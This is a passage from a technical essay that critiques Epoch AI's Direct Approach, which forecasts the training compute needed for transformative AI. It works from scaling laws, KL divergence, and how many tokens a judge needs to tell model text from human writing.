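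Barnett and Besiroglu follow Hoffmann's team in treating the fitted floor E as the entropy, which makes the reducible loss r the KL divergence per token. A target for the KL divergence is then a target for r, and E drops out of the calculation. Whether E is 1.69 or 1.82 makes no difference, as long as it equals the entropy.

### How many tokens an ideal judge needs

A judge who knows p and q exactly can test whether a person or the model wrote a text. The judge starts at even odds, reads one token at a time and multiplies the odds of a human author by p(x)/q(x) after each token x. In the colour language, each red multiplies the odds by 2.4 and any other colour multiplies them by 0.3. A judge who wants 90% confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction. Three reds in a row would be enough. This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published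 in 1945.

The expected number of tokens follows in four steps:

1. On human text, each token adds KL(p‖q) to the logarithm of the odds on average.
2. The judge stops when the total is about +ln 9 or −ln 9, and is right 90% of the time. The average total at that point is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.758.
3. By a result known as Wald's identity, the average total equals the average number of tokens times the average contribution of each.
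4. The average number of tokens is therefore 1.76/KL.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the same formula to estimate how much text is needed to show which of two models predicts better. The difference between their losses replaces the KL divergence. The numerator is 2.65 for 95% confidence and 4.50 for 99%.

An earlier paper, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), reached a similar result for a judge who reads a fixed number of tokens, n. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the judge's chance of mistaking machine text for human text falls roughly as e^(−n × KL), so halving the KL divergence again doubles the text needed.

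The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, but in real text they are not. Barnett and Besiroglu instead model language as stationary (its statistics don't drift as the text goes on) and ergodic (one long sample is representative of the whole). Under those conditions, the average log-probability per token converges to a fixed value over long texts, so the formula still holds approximately. They acknowledge that real language meets neither condition, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back. In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Nuño Sempere accepts the approximation but is a little wary of it, and wonders whether it covers texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

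Sempere also dislikes step 2's assumption that the judge's confidence ends up close to the threshold, though he does not expect it to cause much error. The assumption fails if a model's output is nearly perfect except for rare, obvious flaws, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Suppose the only difference is a feature that appears once per 1,000 tokens in human text and about 250 times less often in the model's. The KL divergence is then 0.0045, and the formula gives 390 tokens. But the judge needs about 890 tokens on average, because he must wait until the feature appears or its absence becomes suspicious. In such cases, the formula underestimates how long the model can pass as human.

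The loss measures KL(p‖q), which sets the judge's speed on human text, but the judge's speed on the model's text depends on KL(q‖p), which the loss does not measure. In the colour language, KL(p‖q) is 0.460 and KL(q‖p) is 0.511. The two are usually close when p and q are close, but a model that occasionally writes something no person would write can have a low loss and still be easy for the judge to identify.

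Developers also don't usually sample from a model's full distribution q. Common settings discard the least likely tokens at each step. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that typical settings exclude 8 to 18% of the tokens people choose. If those tokens were evenly spread, human text would contain one about every 6 to 12 tokens. A judge who knew the settings would recognise a human author at the first excluded token, however low the model's loss. The Direct Approach therefore applies only to a model that samples from its full distribution.

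### From an ideal judge to a human one

People are worse judges than this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert updates in the right direction but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor S:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(Bayes factor)/S

The Bayes factor is the ratio by which an ideal judge would change the odds. They also describe a judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence. They treat this description as interchangeable with the one that uses S, because the average update is the same if S is 1 divided by that fraction.

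They call the average number of tokens a given judge needs to identify the model reliably its k-performance, or k. Combining the steps gives

k = 1.76 S/r, or r = 1.76 S/k

With the published constants, the scaling law gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.227 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 8 tokens to tell its writing from human writing. A human judge who needs 53 times as many tokens (a slowdown of 53) would need about 410. With the refitted constants, the figures are 11 and 600.

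The two descriptions of a human judge imply similar average updates but different accuracy. A judge who notices only a fraction of the evidence, but weighs it correctly, is right 90% of the time at 90% confidence. A judge who underweights all the evidence by a factor of 53 reaches 90% confidence only when the true odds are 9⁵³ to 1, and so is almost never wrong. For this second judge, the average total in step 2 is ln 9 instead of 0.8 ln 9, so the judge needs 25% more text than the formula gives. Sempere objects that such judges could notice their underconfidence and correct for it. He suspects that people also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way.

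According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), people could tell news articles by a model with 175 billion parameters from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Chinchilla law implies that an ideal judge would need only about six tokens to tell such a model's text from human writing, so a judge who was only slower than that would still lean the right way by the end of an article. Readers close to chance must therefore be missing or misreading nearly all the evidence. However, these readers were not trained experts, the kind of judge considered in the Direct Approach.

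### The experiment that would measure the slowdown

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure S. After practising until they were good at the task, volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. S would be the number of tokens they needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different models and kinds of text would test whether S is constant.

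Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how quickly trained judges can tell model text from human writing. Epoch AI says on the page for its interactive forecasting model that no reliable data on this exist yet, and calls S perhaps the most subjective of the inputs.

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) is the closest work, though it predates the proposal. It reports an experiment in which expert raters judged excerpts as more of the text appeared, up to 192 tokens. The raters grew more confident as they read, and they needed much less text to decide that an excerpt was human than to decide that it was machine-written. A single slowdown factor, S, predicts that asymmetry only if the two KL divergences differ greatly or the raters began with a bias. Estimating S from the raters' confidence would also require the ideal judge's speed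 on the same texts.

That speed is harder to calculate than the proposal suggests. The KL divergence between human text and a model is the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, and that entropy is the uncertain floor. For a model with a loss of 1.97, the divergence is 0.28 if the floor is 1.69 and 0.15 if it is 1.82, which would change the measured S by almost a factor of two. Asking people to tell two models apart would avoid this problem, because researchers can calculate the divergence between two known models directly.

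### The inputs and the compute they imply

Barnett and Besiroglu use the method to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. They assume that a model would be transformative if it could write text that an expert could not tell from human writing, provided the text was long enough. Epoch AI uses scientific papers as the example, since automating science would probably speed up economic growth considerably.

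Both S and k came from Epoch's own staff. Barnett and Besiroglu asked team members for estimates and averaged them, using an arithmetic or geometric mean as seemed appropriate:

| Input | 15th percentile | Middle | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor S | 9.85 | 53 | 289 |
| Required k, in tokens | 3,129 | 21,000 | 141,714 |

The distributions are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, so the median is the geometric mean of the two percentiles. For the required k, the staff had in mind the length of a scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at an average of 8.4 pages of 500 words, or 5,600 tokens. (Its page gives the conversion as 0.75 tokens per word, but the 5,600 figure matches 0.75 words per token.) The median k is therefore almost the length of four papers.

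The central case works out as follows:

1. The reducible loss is r = 1.758 × 53.4/21,058 = 0.00445 nats per token.
2. With the unrounded published constants, the formulas for the cheapest model give N = 4.2 × 10¹⁵ parameters and D = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tokens.
3. The compute is 6ND = 5.8 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Other constants fitted to the same Chinchilla runs give different answers for the same r:

| Constants | Parameters N | Tokens D | Compute (FLOP) |
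|---|---|---|---|
| Published, unrounded | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10³⁴ |
| Fixed exponents of 1/3 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10³³ |
| Refitted | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10³² |
| Refitted, outliers kept | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

The steeper fits give lower compute estimates because the target is defined by its distance from the floor. The fits give nearly the same parameter counts and differ almost entirely in how much data is needed to get that close to the floor. Even the lowest token count in the table is over 800 times the number Chinchilla was trained on.

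The staff's uncertainty about S and k matters more than the choice of constants. The next table combines the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| S | k | Reducible loss | Compute, published constants | Compute, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | 3,129 | 0.162 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| 9.85 | 3,129 | 0.0055 | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 8.2 × 10³¹ |
| 289 | 141,714 | 0.0036 | 2.3 × 10³⁵ | 9.3 × 10³² |
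| 9.85 | 141,714 | 0.00012 | 7.0 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁴¹ |

Fooling a good judge with a long text takes 17 to 20 orders of magnitude more compute than fooling a poor judge with a short text, which takes less than the largest training runs had used by 2023. Doubling the length of text that must pass as human halves the reducible loss allowed, which multiplies the required compute by 88 or 49, depending on the scaling law's constants.

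Barnett and Besiroglu show the resulting distribution only in charts, on an axis that runs from 10⁵ to 10⁶⁵ FLOP. If S and k are independent and the published constants are exact, the 15th and 85th percentiles are about 4 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the middle 90% covers about 23 orders of magnitude. They criticise Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI systems with biological brains and evolution, for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is no narrower, though they argue that experiments could shrink it.

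Two smaller choices, neither settled by theory, also greatly change the compute in the central case. Setting k to one average paper of 5,600 tokens lowers it to 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP with the published constants. Keeping k at 21,000 but requiring the judge to be 99% sure instead of 90% divides the central figure by about 430, because the model may then differ more from human text before the judge reaches a verdict.

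### Updating on the absence of transformative AI

About 8% of this distribution lies below 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run when the report came out. Since no training run had produced transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu had to lower that probability. Cutting the distribution off at 10²⁵ would make the probability jump from zero to its full value at that point, even though a failure at 10²⁵ is also evidence against a requirement of 2 × 10²⁵.

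They chose a gradual method. Transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises as a power of the compute of the largest runs. Epoch AI describes the version in its interactive model, where the power is 0.3. If F is the compute requirement, the rate per year is

(C/F)^0.3

so that the expected wait is one year once training runs reach F. The evidence is eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵, all without transformative AI. The probability of seeing nothing in that time is

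exp(−[8(10¹⁷/F)^0.3 + 2(10²³/F)^0.3 + (10²⁵/F)^0.3])

The update multiplies the original weight of each possible F by this probability, then rescales the distribution to add up to 1. The probability is 0.2% if F is 10²³ FLOP, 22% if it is 10²⁵, 68% if it is 10²⁷ and 95% if it is 10³⁰. The power of 0.3 was chosen for smoothing, not estimated. The update also needs to be revised over time, since three more years of runs at 10²⁶ FLOP without transformative AI would cut the probability at 10²⁷ from 68% to 15%.

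In July 2023 Epoch AI added an adjustment in the other direction, because the method is meant to give a soft upper limit on the compute needed. The interactive model moves each estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, leaving 5/7 of the original distance on a logarithmic scale. This cuts an estimate of 5.8 × 10³⁴ FLOP more than 600-fold, to 9 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI gives no derivation for the fraction.

### From compute to dates

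The interactive model compares the requirement with the compute that developers are likely to have each year. It multiplies three projections:

- **Spending** on the largest training run, starting at $61 million in 2023 and limited to a small share of world output.
- **Hardware**, in FLOP per dollar, starting at about 4 × 10¹⁷.
- **Algorithms**, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. The starting point is progress in computer vision, about 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5) a year.

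The first two inputs give the physical compute of a training run, which was about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Multiplying this by algorithmic progress gives effective compute, the amount that would have been needed for the same result with 2023 methods. The model repeatedly draws random values for all the inputs and counts transformative AI as arriving in the first year that effective compute exceeds the requirement. In the adjusted central case, effective compute has to grow to about four million times its 2023 level.

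Epoch AI's page reports a median arrival year of 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI presents these figures as extrapolations of trends, not as its overall view. Some of the page's numbers are doubtful. It lists the constant A as 306, but Hoffmann's value is 406, and using 306 in the code would lower the compute by a little more than half. It also lists annual spending growth as 146% to 246%, which probably should be growth factors of 1.46 to 2.46, since the historical range it cites is 26% to 151%.

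The model also varies the exponents α and β independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. At such a distant target, this shifts the compute estimate by about two orders of magnitude for α and three for β. Drawing the exponents independently makes the spread of compute estimates too wide, because errors in the fitted constants offset each other.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for AI, tested a version of the model in May 2024 whose median year was 2033. Changing only the judges' skill or the length of text had large effects:

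| Change to the inputs | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Required k ten times longer | 2057 |

The slowdown ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Better judges make the date later, because a model's text has to be closer to human text to fool them. Assuming worse judges moved the median much less, since the update already rules out most requirements that earlier training runs had met.

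Convergence Analysis also reran Epoch's original notebook with different scaling constants. Replacing the published constants with the refitted ones lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median year from 2054 to 2044. Keeping the outliers in the refit gave 10³³ FLOP and 2040. These changes are similar in direction and rough size to those in the central case above, although the medians are one to two orders of magnitude higher. Convergence Analysis suspects that the notebook and the interactive model give such different dates because they use different estimates of S and k and generate the distribution of requirements differently.

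### The model with other forecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts on AI and other subjects. Some of their forecasts covered quantities close to the model's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, written with the institute, put those forecasts into the model and left the other inputs at their default values at the time.

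| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

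Slower growth in spending delayed the median most, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress. The starting cost had little effect. Epoch AI had extrapolated past trends, using research published after the tournament closed in October 2022, while the superforecasters expected those trends to slow sharply. Their cost forecast of $35 million for 2024 was probably too low from the start, because GPT-4 had already cost an estimated $40 to 50 million to train in 2022. Epoch AI raised its own growth assumptions in October 2023, which helps explain why the median on its page is now 2029 instead of 2036.

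The tournament had no questions about the slowdown factor, the required length of text or the compute requirement, so the comparison tests only the growth projections, not the Direct Approach itself. The forecasters probably would not have accepted the approach's premises. The model gives a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts', but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year, which may be a stricter test than the model's. The experts' direct answers were also not fully consistent, since they put the chance of such growth at 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100.

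## In what sense the estimate is a bound

Inverting a scaling law gives the least compute that reaches a target loss, but Barnett and Besiroglu call the estimate they get this way an upper bound. Both descriptions can be right because they compare the same number with different alternatives.

The estimate is a minimum for a single training recipe. Under the refitted law, no combination of model size and amount of data reaches a loss of 1.9 with less than 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, provided that the developer trains as Hoffmann's team did and the law holds at that scale.

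If the training recipe can change, the estimate is an upper bound on the compute needed, because a developer who doesn't know a more efficient recipe can still use the old one. By Patel and Han's measurements, for example, the compute estimated from 2019 methods would have been enough for a benchmark result, but 44 times what was needed in 2025. A developer who trains badly can still use more than the estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements.

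The estimate is an upper bound on the compute needed for a capability if reaching the target loss is sufficient for that capability but not necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games are over by then, so the model must play at about grandmaster level, and the compute used to train it is enough to train a grandmaster-level engine. But an engine can also beat grandmasters with moves no person would choose, so it may need less compute. Kaplan similarly thinks that loss usually gives a lower bound on capability, but not an upper one.

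### The argument for an upper bound

The claim that the computed amount is enough for transformative AI rests on five premises:

1. A model whose writing an expert cannot tell from human writing is at least as competent as the people who wrote the originals.
2. The scaling law holds far beyond the runs used to fit it.
3. The law's floor equals the entropy of human text.
4. Enough text exists to train the model.
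5. A low average loss means small errors on the tokens that matter.

If one of them fails, the computed amount may not be enough, and the supposed maximum is too low.

### Indistinguishable text and competence

The first premise rests on the idea that a judge could notice any defect in competence. Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea. The converse is false, as Barnett and Besiroglu stress, because a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a person.

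One objection is that writing a scientific paper is only the last step of research. Somebody has to run the experiment first, and a model trained only on text might write a convincing report of an experiment that never took place. Barnett largely accepts this. He has said that the method is meant to predict when models can reason reliably over long texts, and that he did not defend the further claim that good reasoning would lead to large economic effects, which he also finds questionable.

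A related worry is that important papers go beyond everything written before them, while a model that matches the existing literature might only rearrange it. Barnett answers that GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems. A stronger answer is that a judge comparing the model's papers with real new ones would notice if the model's never contained a new result, provided the judge can recognise one.

The required length of text is harder to defend. A short equation can take months of work that never appears on the page, so a model might need to stay coherent over a text much longer than the finished paper. If the required length is ten papers rather than the roughly four that Epoch AI's staff implied, the maximum compute in the central case is too low by a factor of more than 100.

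### Extrapolating by eleven orders of magnitude

The central estimates of the training compute needed for text that passes as human are 11 to 13 orders of magnitude above the largest of Hoffmann's nine compute budgets. OpenAI's successful forecast for GPT-4 covered about four orders of magnitude.

Barnett and Besiroglu state this assumption and note that power laws also describe other kinds of data and reinforcement learning. But they acknowledge that the form of the law is uncertain and that its constants apply only to one model family and dataset. A small change in slope has a large effect over such a long extrapolation. If the reducible loss fell as C^(−0.15) beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of as C^(−0.178), the central estimate with the refitted constants would rise from 2.8 × 10³² to 7 × 10³³ FLOP. A steeper slope would lower it. The curve could bend either way, so the bound could be too low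 as well as too loose.

### When the fitted floor is not the entropy

The method takes the reducible loss r to be the KL divergence between human text and the model. If E is the fitted floor and H the true entropy of the text, the actual divergence is

KL = r + (E − H)

If the fitted floor E is above the entropy H, treating E as the entropy makes the model look closer to human text than it is. Under the law, more compute can shrink the reducible loss r but not E − H, so the divergence never falls below that difference.

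In the central case, the target is 0.00446 nats per token. The table shows how the required compute changes if the fitted floor is wrong, with the law's other constants kept at their refitted values.

| True entropy compared with the fitted floor | Reducible loss to aim for | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 nats higher | 0.0345 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Equal | 0.0045 | 2.8 × 10³² |
| 0.001 nats lower | 0.0035 | 1.1 × 10³³ |
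| 0.004 nats lower | 0.0005 | 9.6 × 10³⁷ |
| 0.005 nats lower | | unreachable |

The standard error of the refitted floor is 0.03 nats, six times the error that would make the target unreachable, so the direct measurement of the floor is far too imprecise to support a target this close to it. Even if the floor were only 0.01 nats above the entropy, a judge with the central slowdown of 53 could distinguish an infinitely large model's output from real text after about 9,400 tokens.

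There is reason to expect the fitted floor to lie above the entropy, because it describes the best that one architecture, trained in one way, can approach. A model with a limited context, for example, cannot use text from before that context, however large the model becomes. Barnett has replied that the floor should converge on the entropy for a sufficiently flexible family of models, but he agrees that the family Hoffmann's team trained probably would not reach it, partly because of its limited context. A better recipe might get closer, but the compute estimate would then come from a law for one recipe, while the argument that this much compute is enough would depend on a different one.

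### The supply of text

The central case needs 2.3 × 10¹⁶ training tokens with the refitted constants and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ with the published ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow 50% by 2030. After adding images, video and audio, and allowing for data quality and repeated use, it estimated the 2030 supply at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) tokens. The top of that range is almost enough for the refitted requirement but less than a hundredth of the published one.

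With 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, the bottom of the range, no model is large enough to reach the target, because the data term alone is 0.0095 nats, about twice the target. The judge would identify even an infinitely large model after about 9,900 tokens. Under the refitted law, reaching the target takes at least 3.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, whatever the model size.

Epoch AI speculates that text written by AI models could substantially increase the supply of training text. Such text is a doubtful substitute for this target, because a model trained on another model's writing learns that model's distribution, including its differences from human writing, unless some outside check removes them. Synthetic text may still be very useful for teaching mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, but the model then gains competence by a means other than imitation.

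### Average loss and rare tokens

Most tokens in a paper are easy to predict or unimportant. The central target of 0.00446 nats per token adds up to about 25 nats over an average paper of 5,600 tokens. A model could reach that total by matching human writers exactly everywhere except at five tokens where an expert would be certain, and losing 5 nats at each. It would then give the correct token at each of the five positions a probability of 1 in 148. If those five tokens state the paper's findings, the model would get all of them right about once in 70 billion attempts.

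An ideal judge would catch this. The target is lenient, allowing 25 nats over a whole paper, because the method assumes a judge who needs 53 times as much text as an ideal one. For an ideal judge, the allowance would be only 0.47 nats. In that case, if half of human papers have a certain property, such as a correct main result, at least 11% of the model's papers must have it too, because grouping texts into two classes can never increase the KL divergence between human and model. With an allowance of 25 nats, the guaranteed share is practically zero.

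Setting the target for an ideal judge would raise the compute to about 10⁴² FLOP with the refitted constants and 8 × 10⁴⁵ with the published ones. At the central target, the link between loss and competence is a fairly good empirical regularity, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a better predictor, and Kaplan says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Nobody has shown that training concentrates the remaining error on the tokens that matter most, but those tokens are often the hardest to predict, so they may well be the last to improve.

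The mix of training text causes a similar problem. If papers make up 1% of the corpus, an average divergence of 0.00446 nats could mean 0.446 nats on the papers and none elsewhere. The judge would then need only about 210 tokens of a paper. Barnett and Besiroglu would prefer a law fitted to scientific text, but none was available to them.

### Why less compute may be enough

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from more than 200 published evaluations that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Patel and Han's small-scale benchmark results imply a halving time of about 13 months. Over the nearly five years between the Chinchilla paper and December 2026, halving times of 13 and 8 months would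 reduce the compute needed about 20-fold and 140-fold. The refitted central estimate of 2.8 × 10³² FLOP would then fall to between 2 × 10³⁰ and 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Applying such a factor at a distant target is risky because some improvements help more at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most of the gain since 2012 came from such improvements, above all the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. Many of the other improvements they tested had small effects.

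An improvement that multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale changes the scaling law's coefficient, while one whose effect depends on scale changes the exponent. For example, a new recipe that halves the compute needed at 10²¹ FLOP and also raises the exponent from 0.178 to 0.19 would cut the compute needed at the central target tenfold. But a trick that works on small models may do nothing for large ones, in which case the measured rate would overstate progress at the target.

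Recent training recipes differ from Chinchilla's in many ways. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists changes including mixture-of-experts models with 384 experts, a new optimizer, and the use of language models to rephrase training text. The constants in Chinchilla's scaling law therefore no longer describe current practice, but the compute it implies can still serve as an upper bound.

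Reinforcement learning, which leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, weakens the link between loss and capability. Thinking at length before answering doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's article. A model can therefore acquire a capability at a much higher loss than it would need if it learned by imitation alone.

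It is unclear how far reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. That makes it a poor way to acquire broad knowledge, but a little information about which lines of reasoning succeed can evidently be very useful. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. It adds that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

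Long chains of reasoning also shift some of the compute from training to use. The upper bound covers only training compute, so a model trained with far less could still need a lot of compute for each answer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Runs that developers could carry out

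A valid maximum for training compute can be more than anyone could use. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
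| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The limit in the last row arises because a model's layers have to run one after another and training has to process its batches of text in sequence. Adding chips doesn't remove these delays. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. Every figure in the table is below the 2.8 × 10³² FLOP that the central run needs with Chinchilla's recipe, so nobody could carry out that run by 2030.

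In the newer *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expects that compute, data, hardware and energy can keep growing until 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace. Developments since then fit the earlier figure. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's database as reported by Our World in Data. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030.

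Planned data centres suggest a similar scale. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that would be about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP over nine months.

Training compute may grow more slowly after 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training runs will reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that year, on systems costing $140 billion, but that growth will fall to 1.4-fold a year once developers can't increase their spending further. At that rate, training runs wouldn't reach the central estimate until about 2054. If better methods also kept halving the compute required every 13 months, the date would be about 2033. Whether the bound can be reached therefore depends more on algorithmic progress than on chips.

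### A bound in the form of a probability distribution

Because their inputs are uncertain, Barnett and Besiroglu give the maximum as a probability distribution, which they call a soft upper bound.

Let M be the computed maximum and F the compute that transformative AI really needs. If the premises hold, F is never larger than M. For any amount of compute C, it follows that

P(F ≤ C) ≥ P(M ≤ C)

With the published constants, and before any update on the failure of past runs, about 25% of the distribution of M lies below 10³⁰ FLOP. So there is at least a 25% chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough. The chance that more is needed could be below 75%, because transformative AI might arrive by a route that takes less compute.

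Someone who reads the distribution as a forecast of F will therefore expect transformative AI too late if the premises hold. If the premises fail, F can exceed M, and the same reader can expect it too early. Epoch AI's interactive model uses the distribution as a forecast after shifting it down by a fixed fraction to correct for the overestimate that arises when the premises hold.

Barnett expected lower compute requirements than the method's output. In early 2023, his central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. He based this on how long a text he thought Chinchilla could write coherently. If a reader thinks it can write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post, the slowdown factor is between roughly 10 and 50, and the scaling law then gives the compute needed for a paper. This approach replaces a guess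 about judges with an impression of a model's writing, which is easier to form but not much more precise.

Later that year, Barnett gave a distribution centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. One critic had objected that pure imitation is an inefficient way to build powerful AI and that developers would switch to something better. Barnett replied that the method's distribution was not his overall view, and that it made sense to move it down by a few orders of magnitude because it was an upper bound. He also estimated that GPT-4 was about three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 once better algorithms were included, which put 10³² FLOP about 2.3 more steps of that size beyond GPT-4.

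The size of the reduction is still a judgement. Barnett wrote that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought the alternatives were probably worse.

### The bound and the models of 2026

The next table compares the estimates with GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

| Estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|
| Central case, published constants | 5.8 × 10³⁴ | 62 million |
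| Central case, refitted constants | 2.8 × 10³² | 290,000 |
| Barnett's later central estimate | 10³² | 110,000 |
| Refitted, after algorithmic progress to 2026 | 2 × 10³⁰ to 1.3 × 10³¹ | 2,100 to 14,000 |

The compute figure for GPT-6 Astra is an estimate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the figure covers pretraining and fine-tuning, and that Epoch AI works from hardware details when a developer publishes no total. About half the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post says the largest Claude models may have used more.

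According to the refitted law, a run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with Chinchilla's recipe would have a reducible loss of 0.042 nats. A judge with the central slowdown would identify the model after about 2,200 tokens, less than half a paper. Allowing for algorithmic progress raises this to between 3,800 and 5,400 tokens.

Models now do things that seem to require more than that. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete about half of a set of tasks with checkable answers, which take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on its code began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

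For these capabilities, the bound looks very loose. If a model had to imitate people over 21,000 tokens to do such work, it would have needed thousands of times more compute than any known run, even after accounting for algorithmic progress. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning probably explain much of the gap, since both help most where answers can be checked. But errors in the inputs could produce the same gap, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Judges may be worse than Epoch AI's staff assumed, or the work may require a shorter stretch of coherent text.

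The comparison is much less informative about transformative AI. Long software tasks and new theorems do not amount to a new industrial revolution, and the compute required for one could still be well above 10²⁷ FLOP. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on its own code. With an unchanged recipe and the exponent of the refitted law, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 6 times the compute if the floor is 0.5 and about 290 times if it is 0.65. If the floor is 0.7, no amount of compute would reach 0.69. These multiples are far smaller than most of those in the table, but the target comes from OpenAI's expectation rather than from a calculation about judges.

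Released models also do not test the premise about indistinguishable text, because reinforcement learning moves their writing away from the distribution of human text. A judge may therefore find it easier to recognise a 2026 model than an older, weaker one.

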